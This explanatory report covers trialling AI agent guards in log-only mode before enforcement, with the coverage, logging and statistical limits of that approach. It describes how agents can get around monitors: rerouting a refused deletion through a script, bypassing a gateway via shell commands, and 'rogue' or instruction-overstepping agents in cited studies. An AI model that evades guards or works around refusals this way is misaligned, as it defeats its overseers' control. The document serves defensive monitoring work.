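# Log-only deployment of AI guards before enforcement, and what the logs can and cannot predict

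## What a log-only guard does and what it is meant to predict

A guard is a rule or model that checks what an AI system is about to take in, say or do, and returns a verdict of allow or block. It may be one line of policy that forbids refunds above a certain sum, a classifier that scores text for violence, or a second language model that reads every command an agent proposes. Under *enforcement*, a block verdict stops the action. In *log-only mode*, which engineers also call shadow mode, the same guard checks the same live traffic and logs its verdicts without stopping anything.

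Teams usually start a new guard in log-only mode because it may block too much and break work that customers rely on, or block too little to protect anyone. Logging its verdicts on real traffic for a few weeks seems like an easy way to find out whether it does either. AgentCore, Amazon's agent platform, offers this mode for single policies and for the whole policy engine. Its manual page, AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, gives the question for the trial as "What would this policy do to my traffic if it was applied?" That question has two meanings, and a log makes one of them much easier to answer than the other.

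### A coding agent and its guard

In *AGENT-RISK* (2026), Zhao, Xu and colleagues study a coding agent that works on a programming task inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. At each step the agent proposes a tool call, such as a shell command that runs the tests or deletes a file. A second model, the monitor, scores the call for risk, and a gate compares the score with a threshold. The monitor and gate together make up the guard. An *episode* is one run of the agent on a task, from the first call to the last.

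Zhao and colleagues give a toy episode of four calls with made-up scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a gate that blocks anything above 0.94. In log-only mode all four calls run, and the log contains one *would-block verdict*, for the third call. The effect enforcement would have had depends on how the guard blocks. A *stopping guard* ends the episode at its first block, so the third and fourth calls never run and the task stays unfinished. A *retry guard* refuses the third call but lets the agent carry on and try something else. Some guards instead hold the call and ask a person. If the person approves, the episode continues much as in the log, apart from the delay. If the person refuses, the agent is in the same position as after a stop or a refusal by the guard.

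The guard's verdict is wrong if it would block a legitimate action (a *false block*) or allow a harmful one (a *missed harm*). A correct verdict to block can also be redundant, if a rule already in force stops the same request. AWS therefore counts the requests that a log-only policy matched separately from *decision flips*, which are requests where the policy would have changed the final decision, given the policies already active.

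### Monitoring before enforcement in older systems

Security engineers worked this way long before AI agents existed. SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, has an enforcing mode and a permissive mode. In permissive mode, according to SUSE's *SLES SELinux*, the system loads the policy, labels the files and logs every denial, but doesn't block access. Red Hat's *Denials for Permissive Domains* gives an example in which a log entry records a denial for a web-server process, while the accompanying system-call record reads "success=yes". Together, the two records are what this report calls a would-block verdict. For a machine that has so far run without SELinux, Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* advises administrators to switch on permissive mode, reboot, search the log for denials, and switch to enforcing mode only if there are none. Skipping these steps risks leaving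 the machine unable to boot or causing processes to fail.

Web application firewalls, which filter the requests that reach a website, have a count mode for the same purpose. AWS tells customers of its firewall to test changes in a staging environment first and then in count mode on live traffic. According to AWS's *How are the metrics and logs formatted for the count rule action*, the firewall evaluates requests against the rule and reports matches in metrics, request samples and logs, from which the customer can identify legitimate requests that the rule would have blocked. The count depends on the order of the rules. According to AWS's *Validation in staging environment*, the firewall checks its rules in order of priority and stops at a match to carry out that rule's action, so a rule on trial that comes after a blocking rule is not checked against the requests the blocking rule caught.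 Moving the new rule to the front raises its count but does not increase its effect on visitors.

Browsers offer a third version through Content Security Policy, a list a website sends of the places from which its pages may load scripts and other resources. Normally the browser blocks everything else. If the site sends the list under the header Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only, the browser loads everything and reports the violations. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021) describes the intended use, in which developers write a policy from their best estimate of how the site behaves, watch the reports, and enforce the policy once they have gained confidence in it. The developers are uncertain about their own site because large sites load resources that nobody on the team remembers adding.

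The email version is the most fully documented. DMARC lets a domain's owner publish how receivers should treat mail that carries the domain in its From line but fails authentication. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force put the updated specification on the standards track on 20 May 2026. Under the setting "p=none", receivers must not change how they handle failing mail because of the policy, but those that take part send the owner regular reports. Herr and Levine (2026) call this Monitoring Mode in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. Its main use is to find legitimate mail that fails, such as a newsletter that an outside agency sends for the owner. The owner must fix these cases before moving to enforcement, and Herr and Levine warn that this may take many months.

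In all four systems, the monitoring stage serves mainly to find legitimate activity that the rule would break, and a list of verdicts with enough context is sufficient for that. But Herr and Levine also describe a consequence of enforcement that no list of verdicts contains. Mail that passes through a mailing list often fails DMARC. If the receiving system rejects it, the list software may treat the subscriber's address as dead and cancel the subscription, and the subscriber then gets nothing from the list, including messages that would have passed. Reports under "p=none" can include the failing messages but not the cancelled subscriptions, because no rejection has happened to trigger them. For domains whose users might post to mailing lists, Herr and Levine advise at least a month of "p=none" followed by an equally long period of "p=quarantine", which is already a mild form of enforcement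 because receivers treat failing mail as suspicious. They advise the owner to compare what happened to the messages before considering outright rejection.

### Two quantities a team wants from the trial

The team behind the coding agent first wants to know the guard's *verdict rates*, which are how often it fires and how often it is wrong. The team can find the share of logged calls with a would-block verdict by counting. To find the share of those verdicts that are false blocks, someone also has to judge the flagged calls, which are in the log.

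The team also wants to know what would change if it switched enforcement on. Zhao and colleagues track three outcomes for each episode: whether the task failed, whether harm occurred (in their case, whether the agent executed a call that violated a declared policy), and the cost in tokens and calls. Write Y for any one of these outcomes. Each episode then has two values, Y(enforce) if the guard acts on its verdicts and Y(log-only) if it merely records them, and the *effect of enforcement* is the average difference between two worlds:

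$$\Delta = E[\,Y(\text{enforce}) - Y(\text{log-only})\,]$$

A log from a log-only trial supplies Y(log-only) for every episode. It never shows the other world directly.

For some episodes the missing value is easy to fill in. Suppose that nothing else about the system changes when the team flips the switch, and that the agent has no way of knowing that the guard is there. An episode in which the guard would not have changed a single decision then runs the same way in both worlds, and its difference is zero. Let F stand for the event that the guard would change at least one decision in the episode. The effect becomes

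$$\Delta = P(F)\cdot E[\,Y(\text{enforce}) - Y(\text{log-only}) \mid F\,]$$

In this formula, the log gives P(F) and Y(log-only) for the episodes in F. It may not determine Y(enforce) for those episodes, which are the ones the team built the guard for. AWS treats a sustained count of zero decision flips as the sign that promoting a policy will not block current traffic. On the two suppositions above, a zero count also means that enforcement would have had no effect on that traffic. When P(F) is above zero, it limits how much enforcement can change a failure or harm rate, but the team may still not know whether the rate would rise or fall.

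### Why two steps are enough to separate them

Suppose the coding agent has to free disk space on a server. Its first call deletes a directory of archived data that it was instructed to leave alone, and the monitor scores the call at 0.97. The call runs because the monitor is in log-only mode. The agent checks the disk with its second call, finds enough room and reports the task as done. The log now holds one correct would-block verdict, one harm and one success.

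When a retry guard enforces, the agent proposes the same first call, because nothing has happened yet to change its behavior, and the guard refuses it. Agents differ in what they do next, and at least three responses are plausible.

| Second call after the refusal | Would-block verdicts in the log | Change in harm | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears a temporary cache instead | 1 | −1 | 0 |
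| Runs a script that deletes the same directory, which the monitor scores at 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that it cannot continue | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Three agents that differ only in how they respond to a refusal would produce identical logs in a log-only trial, with the same firing rate and error rate for the guard. If the guard then began blocking calls, the first agent might avoid the harm and still finish its task, the second might cause the harm anyway, and the third might avoid the harm but fail to finish its task. A larger log-only trial would not distinguish them, because every episode would still show what the agent does after its call has run.

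The first verdict is the same in both worlds because it depends only on the first proposal, which the agent made before any decision about it. The second proposal can differ because it depends on whether the first returned a command's output or a refusal. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that if the gate never blocks, the agent never receives a block message in the log, so two models of the agent can match on everything in the log and still differ in the harm that follows a retry.

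False blocks make matters worse because enforcement could then cause harm that did not occur in log-only mode. If the first call was harmless, the log would show an episode without harm, but refusing that call could lead the agent to try a harmful workaround.

Verdict rates in the log describe how often the guard fires on the traffic of an unguarded system, so they can differ somewhat from block rates under enforcement. An agent that repeats a refused command five times produces five blocks where the log has one verdict. Enforcement can also produce fewer blocks than the log has verdicts, because a guard that stops the episode when it first fires blocks only once, even if it would have fired three times in the logged episode. Similarly, when SELinux is enforcing, a program that is denied access to a directory never reaches the files inside it, but in permissive mode it continues and can trigger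 further denials in the log.

How much of the second quantity a team can recover depends largely on what a block does. A stopping guard ends the task at the block, so the team doesn't have to guess what the agent would do next. In the toy episode, the team has to choose a value for a stopped task, since the log contains no stops. It also has to know when any harm took place, because harm at the second call would still have happened under enforcement, while harm at the fourth would not. The team can then work out the enforced outcome from the log, under conditions on what the log records and what stays unchanged. With a retry guard, the outcome also depends on how the agent reacts to a refusal, and a log without refusals contains no information about that.

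Zhao and colleagues measured the error that comes from assuming an episode ends at the first refused call. They took one log of 7,200 episodes in which every call ran, about 34% of which contained harm, and considered two retry gates. The looser gate would have blocked at least one call in 14% of the episodes and the stricter one in 41%. Under that assumption, the log forecasts harm in 24.5% of episodes with the looser gate and 10.0% with the stricter. When the gates were enforced, the figures were 28.8% and 16.5%. Both gates reduced harm, but by clearly less than forecast, because some agents continued after the refusal and violated the policy anyway. The experiment's approval rule capped harm at 25%, so the looser gate would have passed on the forecast but failed in practice. The agents came from a single family of open-weight models and were not trying to evade oversight, and the gap could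 well be wider for agents that were.

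## Running the guard without enforcement

Before the trial starts, a team chooses where the guard sits, what it reads, whether it runs before or after the action, how long the trial lasts and what goes into the log. These choices affect what the team can later learn from the log. AgentCore is a convenient example because AWS documents most of these choices and outside engineers have tried the product.

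### Where the guard sits

In AgentCore, the guard is a set of policies held in a policy engine, which the team attaches to a gateway between its agents and their tools. The gateway intercepts and evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to the tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The policies sit outside the agent's code, so a security team can change them without touching the agent. Since June 2026, policies can also use the results of Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's classifiers for harmful content and the exposure of sensitive information, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

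A guard at the gateway logs only the requests that pass through it. An agent with a shell can bypass the gateway and send a payment request with a single command. The log then contains no verdict on the payment, which makes the agent look better behaved than it is.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied how much different guards miss in this way. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. These include calls to a tool server over the web or a local connection, shell commands, files that the harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its calls) writes directly, background processes that outlive the call that started them, and jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler. They compared eight designs across these paths, from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. For each path and design, they worked out whether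 the guard checks the action, the action bypasses the guard, or something outside the policy, such as a network filter, prevents the action.

| Design | Paths checked in any deployment, of 15 | What the guard can read |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for web-based tool servers | 1 | Content and headers of the tool request |
| The same, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Content and headers of the tool request |
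| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | Content and headers of the tool request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
| Permission checks plus a gateway | 5 | The harness's view and the tool request |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel-level control | 13 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

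The kernel-level control covers the most paths but has the least context about them. It can record that a process opened a file, but not which tool call or session the operation belonged to.

Toyoda and colleagues tested the analysis by running the same 15 actions under every design, instead of letting a language model choose the actions. They compared the guard's decision records with those of a separate sensor in the kernel, which recorded what happened on the machine. Before each run, they sent an action that the policy had to refuse, and they began measuring only once the refusal took effect and appeared in the records. A log-only trial needs the same precaution, except that the test action should produce a would-block verdict instead of a refusal. Otherwise the team can't tell whether the guard found nothing or never started.

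With the harness's own permission checks plus a gateway, the guard evaluated all seven tool calls. The other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened network connections and read credentials, took effect in every run without any evaluation. Adding the gateway gave the guard more information to read but did not extend its coverage to any further paths. ActPlane, the kernel-level control in the study, checked seven of those eight actions, allowing six and denying one. It missed the eighth, a network message of a type it could not intercept, and all seven tool calls. By these counts, the two set-ups together would have left one of the 15 actions unchecked.

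The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table comes from analyzing the designs rather than from measurement. This includes much of the worst part of the table, the five paths that bypass every design outside the kernel. "Checked" means only that the action reached the guard, which may still have decided wrongly.

A team without a kernel sensor can do a cruder version of this comparison. If the payment processor lists 1,000 refunds and the gateway log has 900, the log-only results cover 90% of refunds, and there is little reason to think the other 100 resemble those 900. Enforcement could also increase the share missing from the log, because an agent that the gateway refuses may use the shell instead.

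Gaps can also occur inside the log. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a release check that requires every risky tool call in a run to have a score from an identified monitor. In one constructed example, the run failed the check because the monitor scored only one of three risky calls, leaving a transfer and a deletion unscored. The check catches logged calls that the guard skipped, for instance because the team evaluated only a sample. Finding calls that never entered the log still requires an outside record.

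### What the guard reads

An AgentCore policy can check the caller's identity, the tool, the gateway and the call's arguments. In AWS's example, a policy allows a refund if the user is "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500. Such a rule returns the same decision for the same request whether or not it is enforced.

Other rules depend on what happened earlier. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a policy can require an approval before a transfer, limit how many times an action runs, or keep a running total under a budget. Log-only mode can distort these rules' verdicts even if the agent would behave the same way under enforcement.

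Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget proposes purchases of $600, $600 and $300, and the guard's running total counts every purchase that goes through. In log-only mode, the second purchase gets a would-block verdict but still goes through, bringing the total to $1,200, so the third gets a would-block verdict too. With enforcement, the guard would block the second purchase, the total would stay at $600, and the third would fit within the budget. The log therefore contains two would-block verdicts where enforcement would have produced one block. The team can correct for this by recomputing the total from the log without the purchases that the rule would have stopped, provided the agent would still have proposed the rest.

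### One policy or the whole engine

AgentCore has two settings named LOG_ONLY, one for a single policy and one for the whole policy engine. If only one policy is in log-only mode, the gateway still enforces the active policies. According to AWS, the gateway takes no action on the engine's decisions when the whole engine is in that mode, so even a policy marked ACTIVE blocks nothing. AWS recommends the single-policy setting for trying out a new guardrail in production and the engine setting for observing all policies before any enforcement begins. A team that used the engine setting to try one new rule on a running system would turn off its existing protection during the trial.

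The choice also affects what a decision flip means. When only one policy is in log-only mode, AgentCore compares that policy's effect with a decision the gateway enforced, but when the whole engine is in log-only mode, the decision it compares against was never enforced. In that case, if an active rule and a new rule would both deny a request, AgentCore counts no flip for the new rule, even though the request went through.

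Engine-wide log-only mode is still a sensible start for a new installation because AgentCore denies requests by default. It allows a request only if some policy permits it and none forbids it. Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, warns that an enforcing engine with only a blocking policy refuses normal requests as well. In log-only mode, the engine would log a denial for each of these requests but would not block them.

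AWS publishes counts of matches and decision flips as the metrics LogOnlyMatches and LogOnlyDecisionFlips. Another metric, LogOnlyEvalIncomplete, shows when a request was only partly evaluated and its results may be missing matches and flips. The flip count is then a minimum. If a policy has 40 recorded flips and AgentCore failed to finish evaluating 500 requests, the true number is between 40 and 540. AWS advises customers to set an alarm for a sustained rate of incomplete evaluations.

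Promotion takes one command, which changes the policy's mode to ACTIVE and keeps its name, identifier and definition. The team can demote the policy the same way and keep observing it. Either change can take a few seconds to reach the evaluation path, so verdicts from around the switch don't clearly belong to either mode.

The enforced rule should also be the one tested in log-only mode. In AWS's example, a violence filter runs in log-only mode with a threshold of 0.7, but the command that switches it to enforcement also lowers the threshold to 0.65. The flips counted at 0.7 therefore leave out every request with a score between 0.65 and 0.7. The logged scores may not fill this gap, because AWS describes the score metric in one place as covering every request and in another as covering requests that the policy matched. If the second description is right, the metric omits scores below 0.7.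 A team can avoid the problem by starting the trial with a threshold lower than any it might enforce, or by running a short second trial at the final value.

### Rules that go into force together

AgentCore tests each log-only policy against the active policies but not against other log-only policies. This works well for a team that promotes one rule at a time, but the flip counts can be badly wrong if the team promotes several at once.

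Suppose a support agent is allowed to look up orders, but no active policy permits refunds. The team has two policies in log-only mode, one that permits refunds and one that forbids refunds above $500. During the trial the agent requests 1,000 refunds, 60 of them above $500.

| Policies in force | Refunds allowed | Refunds denied | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active policies only | 0 | 1,000 | – |
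| Active policies and the forbid | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Active policies and the permit | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Active policies and both | 940 | 60 | 940 |

AgentCore reports zero flips for the forbid because it already denies all the refunds by default. Once the team promotes the permit as well, the forbid blocks 60 requests. AgentCore reports 1,000 flips for the permit, all from deny to allow, but only 940 refunds go through when both policies are in force.

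The general rule is short. Let D(S) be the decision on a request under a set of policies S. D(S) is "allow" exactly when at least one permit in S matches and no forbid in S matches. With A for the active policies and L for the log-only policies that the team wants to promote, AgentCore reports a flip for policy i when

$$D(A \cup \{i\}) \neq D(A),$$

whereas promoting all of L changes the decision when

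$$D(A \cup L) \neq D(A).$$

If L contains only forbids, or only permits, promoting the set changes a decision exactly when at least one of its policies would change it alone. The team can then find the number of changed decisions by counting the distinct requests with a flip. Adding up the policies' separate totals would count some requests more than once. If L contains both permits and forbids, as in the refund example, the flips don't determine which decisions would change.

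The forbid policy matched 60 requests even though it flipped no decisions. If the traces show which log-only policies matched each request, and whether the existing denial came from an active forbid, the team can compute the joint decision itself. But the 1,000 requests came from an agent that was refused every time, and it may ask for more refunds once they work.

Promoting the permit before the forbid would let refunds above $500 through until the forbid took effect. The forbid can go first without disruption, because its zero flips mean that it changes no decision yet.

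### How the logged verdict can differ from the enforced one

An enforcing guard must decide before the action runs. AgentCore also evaluates log-only policies in line, before it returns the response to the caller, so they use much the same information as enforced policies. This can slow responses during the trial. AWS guarantees that a log-only policy never changes a decision, but not that it adds no delay.

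A team can avoid the delay by running the guard afterwards on a copy of the traffic, but the guard may then read information that did not exist when the agent proposed the action. In the disk-space example from the previous section, a monitor that reads the finished episode finds a deleted archive and scores the deletion as dangerous. If it ran in line, it would have only the command and the preceding conversation, and the score might be much lower. Lookups cause a subtler version of the same error. If a rule checks whether an account is on a fraud list, an evaluation the next morning may find an account that was added after the proposal. A guard that runs afterwards therefore needs its inputs, including lookup results, saved as they were when the agent proposed the action.

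Failed guard calls are easy to overlook in log-only mode because they have no consequences. MuleSoft's gateway software, which can send traffic between agents to Bedrock's guardrails, limits each guardrail call to five seconds by default. If the call fails or takes longer, the gateway rejects the request, unless the customer has chosen to "fail open" and let it pass unchecked. Suppose a guard handles 100,000 requests a day, would block 200 of them and times out on another 300. A log-only trial would show 200 would-block verdicts, but enforcement would reject 500 requests if the guard fails closed. If it fails open, enforcement would reject 200 and let 300 through unchecked.

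Jinno ran into a worse case while testing an enforcing engine with a single policy that covered two model services, one on Bedrock and one on Azure. AgentCore accepted the policy and marked it active, but refused every request to the Azure service, including harmless ones, with an error that a guardrail policy could not be evaluated. Separate policies for the two services solved the problem. Jinno didn't try the faulty policy in log-only mode, where the requests would have gone through. If AgentCore had recorded them as incomplete evaluations, the flip count could have stayed at zero even though enforcing the policy would block every request to the Azure service.

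Guards that use a model can also give different verdicts on the same input. Jinno sent one threatening Japanese sentence four times, and the guardrail blocked it only three times, probably because the sentence scored near the threshold. Four attempts are too few to estimate the block rate well. But if the guard blocked such a sentence 75% of the time, independently on each attempt, an agent or user who tried twice would have a 44% chance (1 − 0.75²) of getting through at least once. The log has one verdict per request, so a reader can't tell that a verdict might have gone the other way unless the log also includes the score.

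Checking outputs changes how a service delivers its answers, and the guard's verdicts don't record that change. Chat applications usually stream answers, showing the words as the model produces them, but a guard that looks for personal data has to read the whole answer first. When Jinno added an output check, the answer from the Bedrock service arrived all at once after about ten seconds, while streamed answers from the Azure service and from an agent Jinno had deployed failed with an error. Deleting the policy did not restore streaming, but switching the whole engine to log-only mode did, so a trial in that mode would not have revealed the problem.

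An output check also comes too late to stop the tool's action. If a tool issues a refund and its confirmation contains an email address, the guard can withhold the confirmation but can't prevent the refund. The agent receives an error and may issue the refund again.

Short tests in a staging environment can find most of these faults before the team relies on the log. Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference* recommends running the same rule in log-only and live mode, and checking both what the guard decided and whether the tool ran. It lists missing inputs and guard failure as separate cases to test.

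### How long the trial runs

For guards with a score threshold, AWS recommends a representative window of days or weeks of production traffic. Whether a window is representative depends on the work. If a company pays its suppliers at the end of the month, a rule about large payments needs to run through month-end, however many requests it has already evaluated.

Changes during the window matter as much as its length. AgentCore calculates flips against the policies active at the time of each request, so promoting another rule halfway through changes what the flip count measures. A new model or system prompt changes the requests themselves. The simplest practice is to log the date of every such change and analyze the periods separately, even if the trial has to run longer.

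### What to record

A team can count matches and flips from AgentCore's metrics, but it needs the individual requests to judge whether a block would have been a mistake, and it has to turn on recording in advance. AWS adds log-only results to the traces only when the customer has enabled tracing on the gateway, and Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* starts by turning on delivery of the gateway's logs. The trace summaries are also incomplete by default. According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, the default setting indexes 1% of spans, the single steps that make up a trace.

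Each proposed action needs a record with at least these fields:

- identifiers for the episode, the step and the tool call, so that verdicts can be matched to actions;
- the tool, its arguments and the identity on whose authority the agent acted;
- the guard's version, score, threshold and verdict, how long it took, and whether it finished, timed out or failed;
- the decision in force, and every active or log-only policy that matched;
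- the result of the action, any change it made, and the times of the proposal, the verdict and the execution.

For a stopping guard, the time of any harm belongs in the record as well.

These fields are enough to count verdicts and work out flips. Some later analyses require returning to a decision and rerunning the system under different conditions. Solozobov calls this counterfactual replay and lists six preconditions for it.

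| Precondition | What the log must hold |
|---|---|
| Model identity | The exact model and its version or checkpoint |
| Decision context | The agent's full input at that step, the tool definitions, and any relevant memory or policy state |
| Randomness | The seed or sampling settings, or stated limits on how far repeated runs may vary |
| The monitor's view | What the guard was given: actions, reasoning, both, or a filtered version |
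| Permissions and policies | The permission decision and the policy state at that moment |
| Environment | Enough to re-create the surroundings and the side effects of tools |

The last of these is the hardest to meet for an agent that changes files or databases. It requires a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the system's state from which the episode can continue. Applying a revised guard to actions already in the log requires much less saved data. For a rule that looks at one request at a time, the exact input to the guard is enough.

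Solozobov scored four existing traces with a simplified tool that tested only some of the six preconditions, and found them unmet in all four. None of the three real traces identified the exact version of the model. The sample is tiny and the traces were not collected for a guard trial, but the result suggests that ordinary agent logs lack the necessary fields unless someone decides to add them.

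The agent's full input and the exact content given to the guard are among the most useful fields to log, but also among the most sensitive, because they can include customers' messages, medical details and passwords. If a guard against data leaks runs in log-only mode, the leak goes ahead and the log stores a second copy of the leaked data. Arcjet includes a test that a sensitive value held locally does not leave the machine as an input to the policy. A team can go further and log only the type of the value, such as "phone number". The team can then still count verdicts, but can no longer run a revised classifier on the original text or ask a person to judge whether a block would have been right.

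A reasonable compromise is to keep identifiers, scores and decisions for all requests, and to keep the full content for a limited time and a small group of readers. The full content has to include some unflagged requests, since any harm the guard missed will be in requests it didn't flag. If the team samples to save space or protect privacy, it should sample whole episodes. Keeping one call in ten at random would preserve all of a ten-call episode only about once in ten billion episodes, and a guard whose verdict depends on earlier calls would be missing most of them. MuleSoft's sampling setting uses the conversation identifier by default, which should keep each conversation's messages together.

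## Estimating false blocks and missed harm from the verdicts

Suppose a log-only trial covers 200,000 tool calls and the guard flags 1,000 of them, or 0.5%. The flagged calls could all be attacks or all be routine file edits, and the count doesn't show how much harm is among the other 199,000. To estimate false blocks and missed harm, people have to judge a sample of both flagged and unflagged calls.

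### Labeling both sides of the verdict

The team draws 200 flagged and 2,000 unflagged calls at random, and reviewers decide whether each one was harmful under the policy. They find 60 harmful calls in the flagged sample and 2 in the unflagged sample. The team then uses the proportion of harmful calls in each sample to estimate the total in the group it came from.

| Guard's verdict | Calls | Labeled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful |
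|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would block | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
| Allow | 199,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 199 |

The guard's *precision*, the share of its would-block verdicts that are correct, is 30%. Its *recall*, the share of all harmful calls that it flags, is 300 out of 499, or about 60%. The other 700 flagged calls are false blocks. They make up 70% of the flagged calls and 0.35% of the harmless ones, and people call both figures the "false positive rate". Here the *false-block rate* means the share of harmless calls that the guard would block, which is 0.35%.

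The scaling matters because the team labeled one flagged call in five but only about one unflagged call in a hundred. If the team pooled the labels without scaling them, it would count 60 of the 62 harmful calls as flagged and report a recall of 97%.

The precision estimate is fairly solid, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 37%. The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on only two harmful calls among 2,000 labeled calls from the unflagged traffic. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for that rate is 0.012% to 0.36%, or between 24 and 718 missed harms in all the unflagged traffic. Even with the 300 caught harms held fixed, recall could be anywhere from about 29% to 93%. If ten times as many labels found 20 harmful calls in 20,000, the range would narrow to between 49% and 71%.

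The team can use its labels better by dividing the unflagged calls into bands by score and sampling more heavily where harm is likelier. If band *b* contains N calls, of which reviewers label n and find x harmful, the estimated number of missed harms is

$$\hat M = \sum_b N_b\,\frac{x_b}{n_b}.$$

Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged calls scored just below the threshold and the other 195,000 scored far below it. Reviewers label 1,000 calls from each band, the same total as before, and find 40 harmful calls in the upper band and none in the lower. The upper band holds an estimated 160 missed harms, and probably at least 115, so recall is unlikely to be above 72%, whereas the simple random sample could not rule out a recall of 93%.

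The lower end of the range has hardly moved, because finding no harm in 1,000 calls doesn't mean that there is none in 195,000. If each call is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in n calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After zero events in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. For the lower band the limit is 0.3%, or 585 calls. With the 160 from the upper band, that would bring recall back down to 29%. Sampling by score therefore helps most with harm that the guard nearly caught. An attack it doesn't recognize at all gets a low score, and finding such attacks takes a large random sample. To show that this guard's recall is at least 90%, reviewers would have to label about 18,000 unflagged calls without finding a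 single harmful one.

*Parallax* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 0% for a guard system that blocked none of 50 legitimate agent actions. With only 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as 6%, or 12,000 false blocks in 200,000 legitimate calls. A stricter configuration of the same system blocked 18 of the 50. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier trained on prompt-injection text, which misjudged ordinary actions such as writing a file or sending an email.

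Calls from the same episode are not independent trials. If 2,000 labeled calls come from 100 episodes, and an agent that does harm tends to do it repeatedly, the effective sample size may be closer to 100 than to 2,000. It is safer to draw episodes at random and compute the confidence interval from the variation between episodes.

### Precision when harm is rare

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested four guards on coding-agent runs that language models had generated from a catalog of security incidents. The best of them, a GPT-4.1-mini model that judged every step, flagged 95.4% of 108 runs in which the agent went rogue and 5.6% of 108 clean runs of the same tasks. The precision that follows from these two rates depends on how common rogue runs are. With recall r, false-block rate f and a share h of harmful runs (the *base rate*),

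$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,h}{r\,h + f\,(1-h)}.$$

Felicia and colleagues did this calculation with a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test set, and got 60%. The other rows below apply the same formula to the judge and to a guard made of 847 pattern rules. That guard had a recall of 86.1% and a false-block rate of 77.8%.

| Share of harmful runs | Precision of the judge | Precision of the pattern rules |
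|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 53% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 9% |
| 1% | 15% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 100,000 runs include 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 95 of them, along with about 5,600 harmless runs. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, it would need a false-block rate below 0.1%, about a sixtieth of the measured rate. A precision figure from a test set that is half attacks is therefore almost useless for predicting precision in production.

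The 5.6% is uncertain because it comes from six runs out of 108. Its 95% interval is about 2% to 12%, which would put precision anywhere between 42% and 80% at the 8.1% base rate. The clean runs were also counterparts of the rogue ones, so they may be harder to tell apart from them than ordinary work would be.

These figures count whole runs, and a run counts as detected even if the guard fires before the agent has done anything wrong. More than three-quarters of the pattern rules' alerts came that early. Reviewers labeling individual calls would have counted those alerts as false blocks. Before labeling starts, a team has to decide whether it is judging calls or runs, and use the same unit for precision, recall and the base rate.

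### Choosing the threshold

Lowering a guard's threshold catches more harm and blocks more legitimate work. With labels in every score band, the team can estimate both effects before changing the threshold. In the example above, lowering it far enough to flag the 4,000 calls just below the current threshold would catch an estimated 160 more harms and add 3,840 false blocks. Precision over all flagged calls would fall from 30% to about 9%, but the precision of the added calls is more useful for the decision. It is 4%, or 24 false blocks for each extra harm caught.

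If a block simply removes the action, blocking a band is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{c+m},$$

where p is the share of harmful calls in the band, c the cost of a false block and m the cost of a missed harm. At 4%, a missed harm has to cost more than 24 times as much as a false block. That may be true of deleted databases and false of slightly rude emails, so one threshold for all tools is rarely the best choice.

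AWS advises customers without labeled data to sample prompts from a high score range (for example 0.8 to 1.0), a low one (0 to 0.2) and an ambiguous middle one (0.4 to 0.7). If the threshold is 0.7, these ranges leave out the calls between 0.7 and 0.8, which a higher threshold would release first. Sampling every range avoids this, provided the log keeps scores below the trial threshold. AWS suggests that customers with a labeled test set compute precision and recall at each threshold, but the precision only applies to live traffic if the test set has about the same share of attacks.

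Public data can also mislead about false blocks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set the thresholds of a guard against questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic searched for the combination that caught the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) while keeping false blocks under fixed limits on two public datasets. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) later reported that two guards set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's production traffic, a difference of almost a factor of two.

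Some teams add a second, more careful model that reviews what the first one flags. It can only overturn blocks, so it lowers false blocks but cannot reduce misses and may increase them. gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's evaluation of the guard in its coding tool Claude Code. The second stage cut false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate after the second stage could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.

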